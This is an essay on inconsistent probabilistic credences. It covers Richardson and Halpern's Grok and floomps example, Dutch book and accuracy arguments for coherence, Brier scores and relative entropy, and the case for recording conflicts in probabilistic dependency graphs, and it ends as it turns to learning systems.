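# Whether tolerating inconsistent probabilistic beliefs helps truth-seeking or hides conflicts in the evidence

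## What makes probabilistic beliefs inconsistent

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences are inconsistent, or "incoherent" as many philosophers call them, when no single probability distribution satisfies all of them. People, committees and computer programs that learn from several sources can end up with inconsistent credences. The inconsistency is easy to miss because each number may look reasonable by itself.

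Writers on probability disagree about what an agent with inconsistent beliefs should do. The standard answer in decision theory is to remove the inconsistency at once. Some computer scientists reply that the agent should first record the conflict, since it may be the only sign that something is unknown or misunderstood, and forcing the beliefs to be consistent can erase that sign. Sceptics of this approach expect the recorded conflicts to remain unresolved.

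### The rules that credences can break

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three requirements for credences in a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as the six faces of a die. No possibility gets a negative credence, the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in any broader claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. With a fair die, each face gets 1/6, so "even" gets 3/6. "Odd or less than 4" gets 4/6 rather than 6/6, because 1 and 3 fit both descriptions but count only once.

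The simplest inconsistency is a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. Exactly one of the two must be true, so the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.05.

Most of the interesting conflicts involve conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. The probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). For example, the probability that a fair die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3.

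A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values of a set of variables. Two yes-or-no variables require four probabilities, and n require 2ⁿ, which always sum to 1. Every other probability about those variables, conditional or not, can be calculated from these by adding and dividing. A set of credences is consistent if some joint distribution yields all of them, and inconsistent otherwise.

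Probabilities can be inconsistent even when each one looks plausible. Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, gives the example of P(a | b) = 0.7, P(b | a) = 0.3 and P(b) = 0.5. Multiplying the first and third gives a probability of 0.35 for a and b together. Dividing that by the second gives a probability of about 1.17 for a, which is impossible.

### Grok and the floomps

*Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson and Halpern, 2021) gives a fuller example. A traveller called Grok is visiting a neighbouring district. From earlier reading, she believes with probability 0.95 that guns are illegal there. After brief conversations with locals, she also believes with probability 0.1 that the law prohibits "floomps", a word she doesn't know. These two beliefs are consistent. Then a traumatic experience persuades her that "floomp" is probably another word for gun. She now thinks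 there is a 0.92 probability that guns are illegal if floomps are, and the same probability that guns are legal if floomps are.

Her last two beliefs already settle what she should think about guns. Either floomps are illegal (0.1), in which case guns are illegal with probability 0.92, or floomps are legal (0.9), in which case guns are illegal with probability 0.08. So the probability that guns are illegal is 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.092 + 0.072 = 0.164. The whole joint distribution looks like this:

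| | Guns illegal | Guns legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floomps illegal | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| Floomps legal | 0.072 | 0.828 | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.164 | 0.836 | 1 |

Her reading told her 0.95. No joint distribution has both numbers in the same cell. (The rule behind the calculation is the law of total probability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran the same check on seven frontier language models and found average gaps of under two percentage points in the two most consistent.)

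The arithmetic does not show which number is wrong. Grok could instead start from a 0.95 probability that guns are illegal and suppose a 0.92 probability that floomps have the same legal status as guns. The probability that floomps are illegal would then be 0.878, and her 0.1 would look like the mistake.

She could resolve the inconsistency in several ways. One is to drop a number, but only some choices work. If she drops the 0.95, her probability that guns are illegal falls to 0.164. If she drops the idea that the words mean the same, she can keep her two original credences. Dropping only the 0.1 for floomps does not help, because the 0.92 limits the probability that guns are illegal to at most 0.92, whatever she thinks about floomps, and 0.95 exceeds that limit.

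She could compromise with credences of 0.5 for guns and 0.5 for floomps, which are fully consistent with the 0.92 but discard nearly everything she learned from her reading and her conversations. Compromises that also weaken the 0.92 keep more of what she learned from each, but Grok would need some way to choose among them.

She could keep all three numbers and note that they clash, or she could look up the law. Richardson and Halpern favour noticing the clash and then looking up the law. They argue that if the clash came from two different meanings of "gun", a hasty repair would destroy her original numbers.

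### What inconsistency is not

Grok was uncertain from the beginning, but uncertainty by itself does not make beliefs inconsistent. A credence of 0.5 in heads is as consistent as a credence of 1. Richardson (2024) writes in *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency* that probability allows for uncertainty but cannot encode conflicting information.

Ignorance is close to the opposite of inconsistency. Richardson and Halpern call a record of probabilities inconsistent when no distribution matches it exactly, whereas an ignorant agent has too many matching distributions to choose from. Before the traumatic experience, Grok had two credences, 0.95 and 0.1, and no view about how they were connected. Many joint distributions fit those numbers, so the probability that guns and floomps are both illegal could be anything from 0.05 to 0.1. Some theorists represent ignorance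 by keeping all the matching distributions, an approach called imprecise probabilities, but this doesn't help Grok when no distribution matches.

A single probability doesn't always show what kind of evidence an agent has. The classical theory of probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes it, divides probability equally among the outcomes both when there is no evidence and when the evidence is evenly balanced, so each of two outcomes gets 0.5 in either case. Grok's compromise would also put her at 0.5, but because she had strong evidence pointing both ways.

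People can disagree without any of them being inconsistent. One forecaster may give a candidate a 0.9 chance of winning while another gives the same candidate 0.2, and subjective Bayesians hold that starting credences may differ without limit so long as each person's own are consistent. Inconsistency arises when one agent adopts both opinions. In another of Richardson and Halpern's examples, Grok's mother has told her that 15 per cent of people who use tanning beds get cancer, and Grok then reads a study that puts the figure at 10 per cent. If Grok adopts both figures, her beliefs are slightly inconsistent.

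The last distinction causes the most confusion, because a well-known philosophical argument that inconsistency can be rational concerns full beliefs rather than probabilistic ones. A full belief is all or nothing, so one either believes a claim or does not. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in their new book. Reviewers found errors in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, and writes in the preface, that this one contains at least one false statement. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet the author seems entirely sensible.

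Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational but the collection is not. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, goes further and argues that a person can rationally believe a set of claims while knowing that they conflict. In Littlejohn's version, friends each write a fact in a visitor's book, and the last one writes that some earlier entry is mistaken. Refusing to believe the last entry would be dogmatic, doubting one particular earlier entry would be arbitrary, and believing nothing in the book would be far too sceptical.

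The author's credences may be consistent whether or not it is rational to hold the corresponding full beliefs. Suppose the book makes 300 statements, the author gives each a credence of 0.99, and errors occur independently. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the author should be about 95 per cent sure that the book contains an error. A single joint distribution yields all these probabilities, and the paradox appears only when the author rounds the high credences up to full beliefs.

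Unlike the author's credences, Grok's are inconsistent. Consider three claims: guns are illegal, floomps are legal, and the two have the same legal status. At most two of them can be true together, so under any probability distribution their probabilities add up to at most 2. Grok's credences are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.92, which add up to 2.77. At most 300 of the author's 301 claims can be true together, and the author's credences add up to about 298, which is within the limit. If a credence of 0.9 is enough for full belief, both hold full beliefs that contradict each other, but only Grok's credences are inconsistent, so an argument that excuses the author does not yet excuse Grok. Credences can also be inconsistent when full beliefs are consistent. The person with 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation fully believes at most one of them, but the two credences add up to more than 1.

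### Three things that "tolerating" can mean

Tolerating an inconsistency can mean recording it, delaying its repair, or acting while it lasts. Grok records the conflict if she writes down all three numbers and where each came from. She delays the repair if she leaves the numbers unchanged until the library opens tomorrow. She acts on inconsistent credences if somebody offers her a gun this afternoon and she has to accept or refuse before she has resolved the conflict.

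Recording a conflict is separate from delaying its repair. Grok could record the conflict and repair it within the minute, keeping the old numbers in a notebook while she reasons with the new ones. An agent can also delay the repair without recording anything, because it has not noticed the conflict. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repair one small part of their beliefs at a time. It points out that a narrow focus leaves some inconsistencies unnoticed, and that fixing one can create others elsewhere.

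Recording a conflict also carries different risks from acting on it, so a reason to record it is not necessarily a reason to act on it. Recording takes some storage and attention, but acting on an inconsistency can do direct harm. Richardson and Halpern concede this in their ethics statement, where they say they can imagine a model of this kind giving biased and badly thought-out conclusions if people use it without waiting for it to become consistent.

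### Consistent by construction

Some ways of storing beliefs make it impossible to record a conflict. A representation is consistent by construction when it can express only one joint distribution. The standard example is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from influences to what they influence. Each node has one table giving the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

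Charniak illustrates this with the example of coming home at night and wondering whether his family is out. The probability that they are out is 0.15. An outdoor light is on with probability 0.6 when they are out and 0.05 when they are home. These three numbers give an overall probability of 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.13, that the light is on. Suppose he also kept count for a year and found the light on 40 per cent of evenings. The network has no place for that figure, because the light's node has a single table, which already holds the 0.6 and the 0.05. He would have to either change the tables to fit the count or ignore the count.

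A joint distribution over the five variables in Charniak's full example takes 31 numbers, but the network takes only ten because it assumes that most variables affect each other only through their neighbours. Charniak shows that if the probabilities in each table add up to 1, the whole network is consistent and defines exactly one joint distribution. This guarantee helps anyone building a large system. The builders of PROSPECTOR, an earlier system without it, had to add special techniques for handling inconsistent probabilities.

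Grok runs into the restriction as soon as she draws an arrow from floomps to guns. The table with her 0.92 replaces her 0.95, and she has to decide immediately what to do with the old number. Richardson and Halpern propose an alternative, the probabilistic dependency graph (PDG). In a PDG, the probabilities are attached to the arrows, several arrows may point to the same variable, and their numbers may conflict.

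Richardson quotes an old newspaper saying that a man with one watch always knows the time and a man with two is never sure. A Bayesian network is like the single watch. It guarantees that its probabilities are consistent with each other, but they can still be wrong, just as a single watch can be slow.

### Measuring the gap between beliefs, and the gap to the truth

Conflicts differ in size, and relative entropy is the usual way to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over the same outcomes it is

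D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the logarithm of how much more probable p makes the outcome than q does. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and otherwise positive.

For Grok, let p be the probabilities she got from her reading about guns (0.95 illegal, 0.05 legal) and q the probabilities her other beliefs imply (0.164 and 0.836). With natural logarithms, D(p ‖ q) = 0.95 × log(0.95/0.164) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.836), which is about 1.53. For the tanning beds, with the mother's 0.15 as p and the study's 0.10 as q, it is about 0.012, less than a hundredth as much. Swapping Grok's two distributions changes her result to 2.07, so relative entropy is not a distance in the everyday sense, and anyone who uses it has to say which distribution comes first.

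Relative entropy compares beliefs with other beliefs, while the Brier score compares them with the facts. It treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and squares the difference between the two. A lower score means the credence is more accurate. Grok's credence of 0.95 that guns are illegal scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 if they are illegal and 0.95² = 0.9025 if they are legal. The score for several claims is the sum of their squared differences.

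Making Grok's beliefs consistent can improve or worsen her score. Suppose she keeps her probability for floomps at 0.1 and cuts her probability for guns from 0.95 to 0.164. Her total score for the two claims then worsens from 0.81 to 1.51 if guns and floomps are both illegal, and improves from 0.91 to 0.04 if both are legal.

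## The case for removing inconsistency at once

When Grok cut her probability for guns from 0.95 to 0.164, her beliefs became consistent but could end up further from the truth. Defenders of consistency accept that a particular repair can make beliefs less accurate, but they argue that inconsistent credences have a fault that consistent ones never have, and that an agent gains nothing by tolerating it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to argue for this in the 1920s and 1930s. Later philosophers, including Joyce (1998) in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* and Pettigrew (2018) in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, have based their arguments on accuracy.

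Both arguments apply to an agent with a credence of 0.2 in some claim E and 0.7 in not-E. These add up to 0.9 instead of 1.

### The Dutch book argument

As Hájek explains in *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument assumes that an agent with credence p in a claim regards p dollars as the fair price of a bet that pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and is equally willing to buy or sell at that price. If the agent has credence 0.2 in E and 0.7 in not-E, a bookmaker can buy a bet on E for $0.20 and a bet on not-E for $0.70. The agent collects $0.90 but must pay out $1.00, because one of the bets must win, and so loses $0.10 whether or not E is true.

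A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If an agent has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, a bookmaker can sell the agent a bet on each for a total of $1.05, and the pair will return exactly $1.00. If the credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the bets from the agent instead.

The Dutch book theorem extends this to all the rules of probability. If an agent's betting prices break any of them, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, is that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Hájek complains that people often leave out the converse, although the argument fails without it, because agents who obey the rules might be just as exposed to guaranteed losses as those who break them.

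Ramsey used the bookmaker mostly as an illustration. A bet that pays $1 if E is true and a bet that pays $1 if E is false together guarantee a dollar. The agent values that dollar at $1.00 when it is offered directly and at $0.90 when it is offered as two bets. Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on how the options are presented, and he regarded the laws of probability as an extension of logic to partial beliefs. Brad Armendt, a later defender, calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency".

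### From betting prices to beliefs

The weakest premise is the one that ties credences to prices. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly bet on winning it even at more than the bet's expected value, so the price they pay is weak evidence of what they believe. The argument also depends on what Hájek calls the package principle, that the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values. This principle can fail too, since two small prizes may each be useless to the person at the bus stop but together cover the fare. An agent who rejects the principle can price the bets at $0.20 and $0.70 and still refuse to sell them together.

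Defenders of the betting argument can follow the philosopher David Christensen in stipulating an agent who cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally. They can then argue that whatever is wrong with this agent's beliefs would be wrong with anyone's. They can also replace dollars with units of utility, but Hájek points out that the usual definition of utility already relies on a theorem that gives the agent consistent probabilities, so the bets add little.

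An agent with inconsistent credences can also decline to bet, or be offered favorable bets. If somebody sold the agent a $1 bet on a proposition and another on its negation for a total of $0.90, the agent would make ten cents whatever happened. Hájek has called this a Czech book, and it seems to cancel the original argument. His solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also describes, is to assume that agents accept any bet they regard as fair or better than fair. An agent with consistent credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would then buy the two bets at $0.20 and $0.70, and make the same ten cents. On this assumption, any agent can make a guaranteed gain, but only inconsistent agents are exposed to a guaranteed loss.

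Even a perfect version of the argument might not show that inconsistency hinders truth-seeking. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected in 1979 that a certainty of losing money has no bearing on whether one's beliefs are true. Christensen imagines a police force that tortures anyone who violates probability theory. People would then have an excellent reason to be consistent, but the threat would not make their existing beliefs about the weather any worse. Ramsey's idea of a divided mind answers this objection better than the loss of ten cents does, although it still locates the fault in how the agent values bets.

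### The accuracy argument

Joyce shared this worry and looked for a fault in the beliefs themselves. He treats credences as estimates, which, unlike guesses, are judged by how close they are to the true value. It can make sense to estimate that a baseball player will get 3.27 hits in the next ten at-bats, although nobody can get exactly 3.27 hits. The table gives the Brier score, one measure of closeness, for the agent's credences and for three consistent alternatives.

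| Credence in E | Credence in not-E | Brier score if E is true | Brier score if E is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.130 | 0.130 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.280 | 0.080 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.980 | 0.180 |

Lower scores are better, so moving to 0.25 and 0.75 helps whether E is true or false. The agent can know this without knowing anything about E. Philosophers say that the new credences accuracy-dominate the old ones. The other two alternatives each do better in one case and worse in the other.

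De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage used the same mathematics in a game where the player tries to lose as little money as possible. The player receives a dollar, names a number for each claim, and later repays the average squared error. The agent's numbers would cost 56.5 cents if E is true and 6.5 cents if it is false. Naming 0.25 and 0.75 instead would save a quarter of a cent either way. In 1981 the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz treated the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy, which matters to anyone who wants true beliefs, even when no money is at stake. Joyce thought that Rosenkrantz's defence of this measure begged the question, and looked for conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet.

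A diagram shows why the improvement is the same whether E is true or false. The horizontal axis is the credence in E, and the vertical axis is the credence in not-E. Perfect accuracy is the point (1, 0) if E is true and (0, 1) if it is false. Consistent credences lie on the straight line between these points, since each pair adds up to 1. The agent's credences, (0.2, 0.7), are just below the line. The nearest point on the line is (0.25, 0.75), and the step to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, this step reduces the squared distance to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) by its own squared length, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

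Each additional claim adds a dimension. Each possible combination of truth values is a corner, and de Finetti proved that the consistent credences are exactly the weighted averages of these corners. They form a shape without dents or holes, so for any point outside the shape, the nearest point in it is closer to every corner than the outside point is.

Joyce proved a more general theorem. If a measure of inaccuracy meets six conditions, then for every inconsistent set of credences there is a consistent set that is less inaccurate in every possible world. His conditions are:

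- **Structure.** Inaccuracy is never negative, varies continuously with the credences, and grows without limit as a credence moves away from the truth.
- **Extensionality.** It depends only on the credences and on which claims are true.
- **Dominance.** Moving one credence closer to the truth, while the others stay the same, always reduces it.
- **Normality.** If two sets of credences are equally far from the truth on every claim, they are equally inaccurate, even in different worlds.
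- **Weak Convexity.** If two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either.
- **Symmetry.** If two sets are equally inaccurate, a compromise that leans towards one is exactly as inaccurate as its mirror image, which leans towards the other.

Pettigrew adds two premises to turn the mathematics into an argument about rationality. The first is that accuracy is what makes credences epistemically good. The second, taken from ordinary decisions, is that it is irrational to choose an option when another is better however things turn out. For example, it would be irrational for someone who prefers to carry an umbrella in both wet and dry weather to leave it at home.

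The principle needs a limit, because sometimes every option has a better one above it. In Pettigrew's case Name Your Fortune, a person receives whatever sum of money they name. They could always have named more, yet they have to name something. Pettigrew therefore condemns an option only when some better alternative is not itself dominated. Consistent credences are undominated alternatives of this kind, so the accuracy argument has a converse, as the Dutch book argument does. The strongest current version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), is that every inconsistent set of credences is dominated by some consistent set, and no consistent set is dominated. This holds for every accuracy measure that is continuous and "strictly proper", meaning that anyone with consistent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others.

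### Whether the accuracy measure begs the question

The result depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose we add up the absolute differences between credences and truth values instead of the squared differences. Credences of 0.2 in E and 0.7 in not-E would then score 1.5 if E is true and 0.5 if it is false. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would score the same, and no consistent pair would do better in both cases, so this measure does not penalize the agent's inconsistency.

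Weak Convexity excludes the plain measure because, under that measure, the midpoint between two equally accurate sets of beliefs may be no more accurate than they are. Joyce defends the condition by arguing that if a change in belief does not improve accuracy, a change twice as large in the same direction should not either. But the plain measure meets that requirement, so his argument supports a weaker condition than the one he uses.

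Strict propriety gives a better reason to reject the plain measure. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in a claim expects a plain error of 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, but would expect an error of only 0.25 if they switched to a credence of 0. Under the plain measure, people therefore expect to do better by rounding any credence below one half down to 0. In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Joyce argued that any consistent set of credences is the only right response to some possible evidence, and that a good measure should not give people a reason to abandon it.

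Several measures are strictly proper, and which credences count as an improvement can depend on the measure. Pettigrew gives the example of Phil, whose credences are 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. Some consistent credences beat Phil's in every case on a logarithmic measure, and others do so on the spherical score, but none beat his on both. If Phil does not know which measure is correct, no change is certain to be an improvement. Pettigrew therefore argues that the Brier score is the only legitimate measure, while Joyce thinks the argument for consistency does not need such a restriction.

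Another objection, from Ben Levinstein, is that how much a belief's accuracy matters may depend on how things turn out. For example, beliefs about a stranger's well-being matter more to someone who later falls in love with that stranger. If the weights on the claims vary in this way, the dominance argument fails. Joyce can set this case aside by insisting on accuracy alone, but he grants that accuracy is only one of several virtues of beliefs. A set of credences that is more accurate in every world might therefore still be worse in another respect, such as how well the agent can justify it.

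### Decisions and explosions

A practical argument for consistency is that inconsistent credences can support opposite choices in the same decision. This argument requires neither a bookmaker nor a measure of accuracy. Suppose an agent has credence 0.2 in E and 0.7 in not-E, and a ticket that pays one dollar if E is true costs 22 cents. The first credence makes the ticket worth 20 cents, so the agent should refuse it. The second leaves 0.3 for E, which makes the ticket worth 30 cents, so the agent should buy it. Pettigrew gives a similar case in which someone's credence in rain is 0.9, but their credences in rain under one prime minister and rain under another add up to only 0.2. Whether they should take an umbrella then depends on which credences they happen to use.

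The agent has to either buy the ticket or decline it, but it could decide by a fixed rule, such as always using its credence in E. Pruss has devised a far more sophisticated rule for calculating expected values from inconsistent credences that satisfy certain conditions, and a person who follows it avoids every Dutch book. The agent could also use 0.25 for today's purchase and keep a record of the original 0.2 and 0.7. The practical argument is strong against acting on whichever number comes to mind, but it doesn't rule out any of these policies.

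The worry is more dramatic in classical logic, where a contradiction implies every statement. Logicians call this explosion. From "it is raining" one may infer "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", and adding "it is not raining" lets one infer that the moon is made of cheese. The agent's credences explode in the same way if a reasoner treats them as equations. They add up to 0.9, but the rules of probability require them to add up to 1, so 0.9 = 1. Subtracting 0.9 from both sides and multiplying by ten gives 0 = 1, so all numbers are equal, and a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow is also a credence of 0.99.

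This would be fatal for a program that accepted every stored number as an axiom and drew every conclusion it could. People with inconsistent credences do not reason like that, and Makinson's author does not start believing that the moon is made of cheese. Logicians have also designed paraconsistent logics, which block the inference. The defender can reply that anyone who blocks it needs a principle for deciding which inferences are still safe. Without such a principle, the damage in the example is modest, since the agent gets 0.2 for E by one route and 0.3 by another, the same trouble it already had with the ticket.

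### Agents with limited computing power

Finding the agent's inconsistency takes one addition, but checking a large set of credences can be far beyond the capacity of any person or machine. A hundred yes-or-no claims have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of truth values, roughly 10³⁰, and no known method of checking avoids this exponential growth in every case.

Consistency is even harder to achieve with logical truths, because the rules of probability require a credence of 1 in all of them and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no general procedure can determine whether a sentence is one. Someone who has no idea whether a complicated formula is a logical truth might reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in it. If it turns out to be one, selling a $1 bet on it for 50 cents was guaranteed to lose money. They might have avoided the loss by picking a credence of 0 or 1 at random, but it is hard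 to see how that would have been more rational.

Defenders of consistency answer that it is an ideal. Hájek describes the Dutch book argument as suitable for logically omniscient agents and not for humans. Joyce relaxes the demand for people whose opinions are too vague to be exact numbers. He argues that at least one consistent set of credences must fit everything they think. An agent who is sure only that E is unlikely meets this standard.

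Treating consistency as an ideal leaves the theorems intact but weakens the case for removing inconsistency at once. Neither theorem accounts for the time and effort needed to find better credences, and an agent that spent an hour improving its Brier score by 0.005 might have used the hour better. Repairing one part of a large set of credences can also create new conflicts elsewhere, as Samiei and colleagues found. Some philosophers, including Julia Staffel, respond that moving closer to consistency has value even for agents who never reach it. This view requires a way to measure degrees of inconsistency.

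The agent with conflicting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 can see the conflict and could fix it in a second, so limited computing power does not excuse leaving it in place. Limited computing power excuses, at best, conflicts that an agent has not found or lacks the resources to fix.

### Which credence was wrong

That agent may have difficulty knowing which credence to change. Suppose E is the claim that a biased coin will land heads, and the agent has good evidence that the chance of heads is 0.2. Its credence of 0.2 in E is then correct, and its credence of 0.7 in not-E is wrong. Weighting the scores in the table by the true chances gives the agent's present credences an expected score of 0.330. The dominating pair, 0.25 and 0.75, has an expected score of 0.325, and the correct pair, 0.2 and 0.8, has 0.320. But if the agent keeps the 0.7 and raises its credence in E to 0.3, its credences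 become consistent but less accurate, with an expected score of 0.340.

The dominating pair can also lead to worse decisions. An agent that relies on its credence of 0.2 in heads correctly refuses the 22-cent ticket. After moving to 0.25, it buys the ticket and loses two cents on average. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives a larger example. Joshua has credences of 0.2 in both heads and tails, although he knows that the chance of heads is 0.2. The nearest consistent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. As a pair, they are certain to be more accurate than his own, but they move his credence in heads away from the known chance. In one decision, Joshua chooses an option worth 4.6 on average if he uses his original credence in heads, and one worth 3.8 if he uses the repaired credence.

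Joyce thinks Joshua's credences are defective because other credences beat them in every case. But he thinks Joshua should respond by thinking harder about his evidence, which supports 0.2 and 0.8, rather than by adopting 0.5 and 0.5. In a 2013 discussion that Konek quotes, Joyce compares dominance to the remark that Hitler was worse than Franco in every way, which does not praise Franco. Pettigrew also denies that a person with dominated credences must move to the ones that dominate them. He reports that Joyce now prefers to rest the argument on the principle that any evidence supports the dominating credences better than the dominated ones. The coin fits this principle, since the chances favour 0.25 and 0.75 over the agent's own credences, and 0.2 and 0.8 over both.

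The philosophers who have done most to show that inconsistency is irrational do not recommend the quickest repair, which is to adopt the nearest consistent credences. Their arguments support this repair best when the agent has no evidence about which credence to distrust. It is then a sensible choice because it is certain to be an improvement and no other change is certain to do better.

An agent that makes this repair and discards the old numbers will find it harder to follow Joyce's advice later. The same repair also turns credences of 0.1 and 0.6, or of 0.3 and 0.8, into 0.25 and 0.75. Someone who sees only the repaired pair cannot tell which pair the agent started with, or whether there was ever a conflict.

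## The case for recording inconsistency

Richardson opens his dissertation by defending inconsistency, largely because of what a quick repair can destroy. He wants agents to be able to record a conflict, measure it and work on it, which they can't do with a representation that is consistent by construction.

"Make no mistake: inconsistency is bad," he writes, and he accepts that an agent that stays highly inconsistent for a long time has a problem. But he argues that guaranteeing consistency has drawbacks, and that they are greatest when the agent has misunderstood something basic.

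### Being wrong about more than the numbers

An agent can have the right model of the world but a wrong number in it, such as a credence of 0.7 where the evidence supports 0.6, and more data will usually correct the number. Richardson points out that the model itself may also be wrong. The agent may be using a meaningless concept, confusing cause with effect, or trusting someone who is manipulating it. More data may not help if the agent has no variable for what it has misunderstood.

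The word "jade", for example, covers two minerals. Jadeite has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre, and nephrite about 3.0. Suppose a collector who doesn't know this asks two dealers how likely a piece of jade is to have a density above 3.2. One dealer, who sells mostly jadeite, says 0.95, and the other, who sells mostly nephrite, says 0.05.

If the collector adopts both numbers, their credences are inconsistent. Averaging the numbers gives 0.5, which is consistent and might be correct for a piece from a mixed drawer. But 0.5 is a poor estimate for pieces from either dealer, and it gives the collector no reason to suspect that there are two minerals. The original numbers do, because two experienced dealers would be unlikely to disagree that much about the same kind of stone.

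Richardson compares the always-consistent agent to a programmer who must reorganise a large program in an editor that displays only code that compiles. Half-finished rewrites usually don't compile, so the programmer can make only small changes. He thinks learning to see things in a completely different way also passes through a period of confusion.

The comparison is suggestive, but an agent can sometimes move directly from one consistent picture to another, as the collector would after reading a book on minerals. Conflict is also an unreliable sign of deep error. A collector who buys only from the jadeite dealer is just as wrong about jade but has no conflict to record. Recording can therefore help only with misunderstandings that produce a conflict.

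### Waiting and undoing

An agent that can store only one joint distribution has to finish processing each new number before storing it. Richardson complains that such an agent can't think the number over or wait for clarification. The collector would have to decide before leaving the second dealer's counter whether to believe him, ignore him or compromise.

Software engineers also face conflicting information when they gather requirements for a new system. Hunter and Konieczny warn in *Approaches to Measuring Inconsistent Information* that resolving a conflict too early can force an arbitrary choice that constrains later work.

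Waiting is more attractive if the agent can keep working in the meantime. *Managing Inconsistent Specifications* (Hunter and Nuseibeh, 1995) gives the example of two developers designing a system for a bank. One specifies that a cashier has exactly one terminal, and the other specifies exactly two. Both specifications imply that a cashier has at least one, so the team can rely on that while the disagreement lasts.

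Early repair can also be hard to undo. Richardson and Halpern point out that adding an arrow to a PDG doesn't change the existing numbers, so an agent that changes its mind can delete the arrow. They contrast this with a Bayesian update, in which an agent that learns E replaces its probability for every claim with that claim's probability given E.

An update can destroy information about earlier beliefs. Suppose Ann gives four horses chances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 of winning a race, while Ben gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Both hear that the last two horses have withdrawn, and both now give each remaining horse a chance of 0.5. If the news turns out to be false, neither can work out the old chances from the new ones.

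Evidence that only shifts the odds is easier to reverse. If a report multiplies the odds of a claim by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, an agent that remembers the factor can divide by it to recover the original odds.

The danger of losing the original numbers is a good reason to preserve them, but an agent can do that in a record outside its beliefs. Ann can write her original chances on a piece of paper. The collector can note what each dealer said and use 0.5 in the meantime. Scientists routinely keep their raw data after fitting a model to it. An agent that wants to wait before using a new report can store it separately until then.

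An archive is of little use if the agent never has a reason to consult it. Hunter and Nuseibeh address this by labelling every statement with its source and giving each conclusion the labels of all the statements used to derive it. In the bank example, the contradiction would carry three labels, one for each developer's statement and one for the rule that "exactly one" excludes "exactly two". The team then knows that at least one of those three statements is wrong and can look for the mistake there without changing the rest of the specification.

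A program could run the same check on an archive. This reply counts against the claim that the conflict must be among the agent's beliefs. But an archive with labels, regular checks and links to the agent's current reasoning is effectively a record of inconsistency, so it would provide most of what Richardson wants from recording the conflict.

### Two watches

Programmers often prefer one library for telling the time to two, because two might disagree. Richardson thinks this policy has a hidden drawback. People trust a result more when independent methods produce it, but the methods can confirm each other only if they could have disagreed. Physicists who measure a constant in two ways, for example, have to be prepared for two values. An agent that avoids disagreement by holding only one answer also loses this kind of confirmation.

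He is right about confirmation, as a calculation shows. A traveller thinks it equally likely to be before or after noon and has two watches. Each has a 0.9 probability of being right about which it is, and their errors are independent. Both watches are right with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01, so if both show a time after noon, the probability that it is after noon is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. If the second watch copies the first, they always agree, so their agreement leaves the probability at 0.9.

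However, the traveller's beliefs are consistent throughout. A single joint distribution covers the time and both readings, with a 0.18 probability that the watches disagree. If they do, the traveller's probability returns to 0.5. Confirmation therefore requires two readings that can differ, but the traveller doesn't need to hold conflicting beliefs about the time.

Richardson still has a point about agents that lack such a model. The traveller needed to know how often each watch is wrong and whether the watches tend to be wrong together. The collector knew nothing comparable about the dealers, and a good model of them would have needed a variable for the mineral each one sells. Someone with two numbers and no idea why they differ can write both down immediately, but must make assumptions about the sources to model them.

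### Learning systems with conflicting parts

Richardson also argues that modern AI systems have been moving away from the probabilistic consistency their designers aspire to, and that tolerating inconsistency is critical to how these systems learn.

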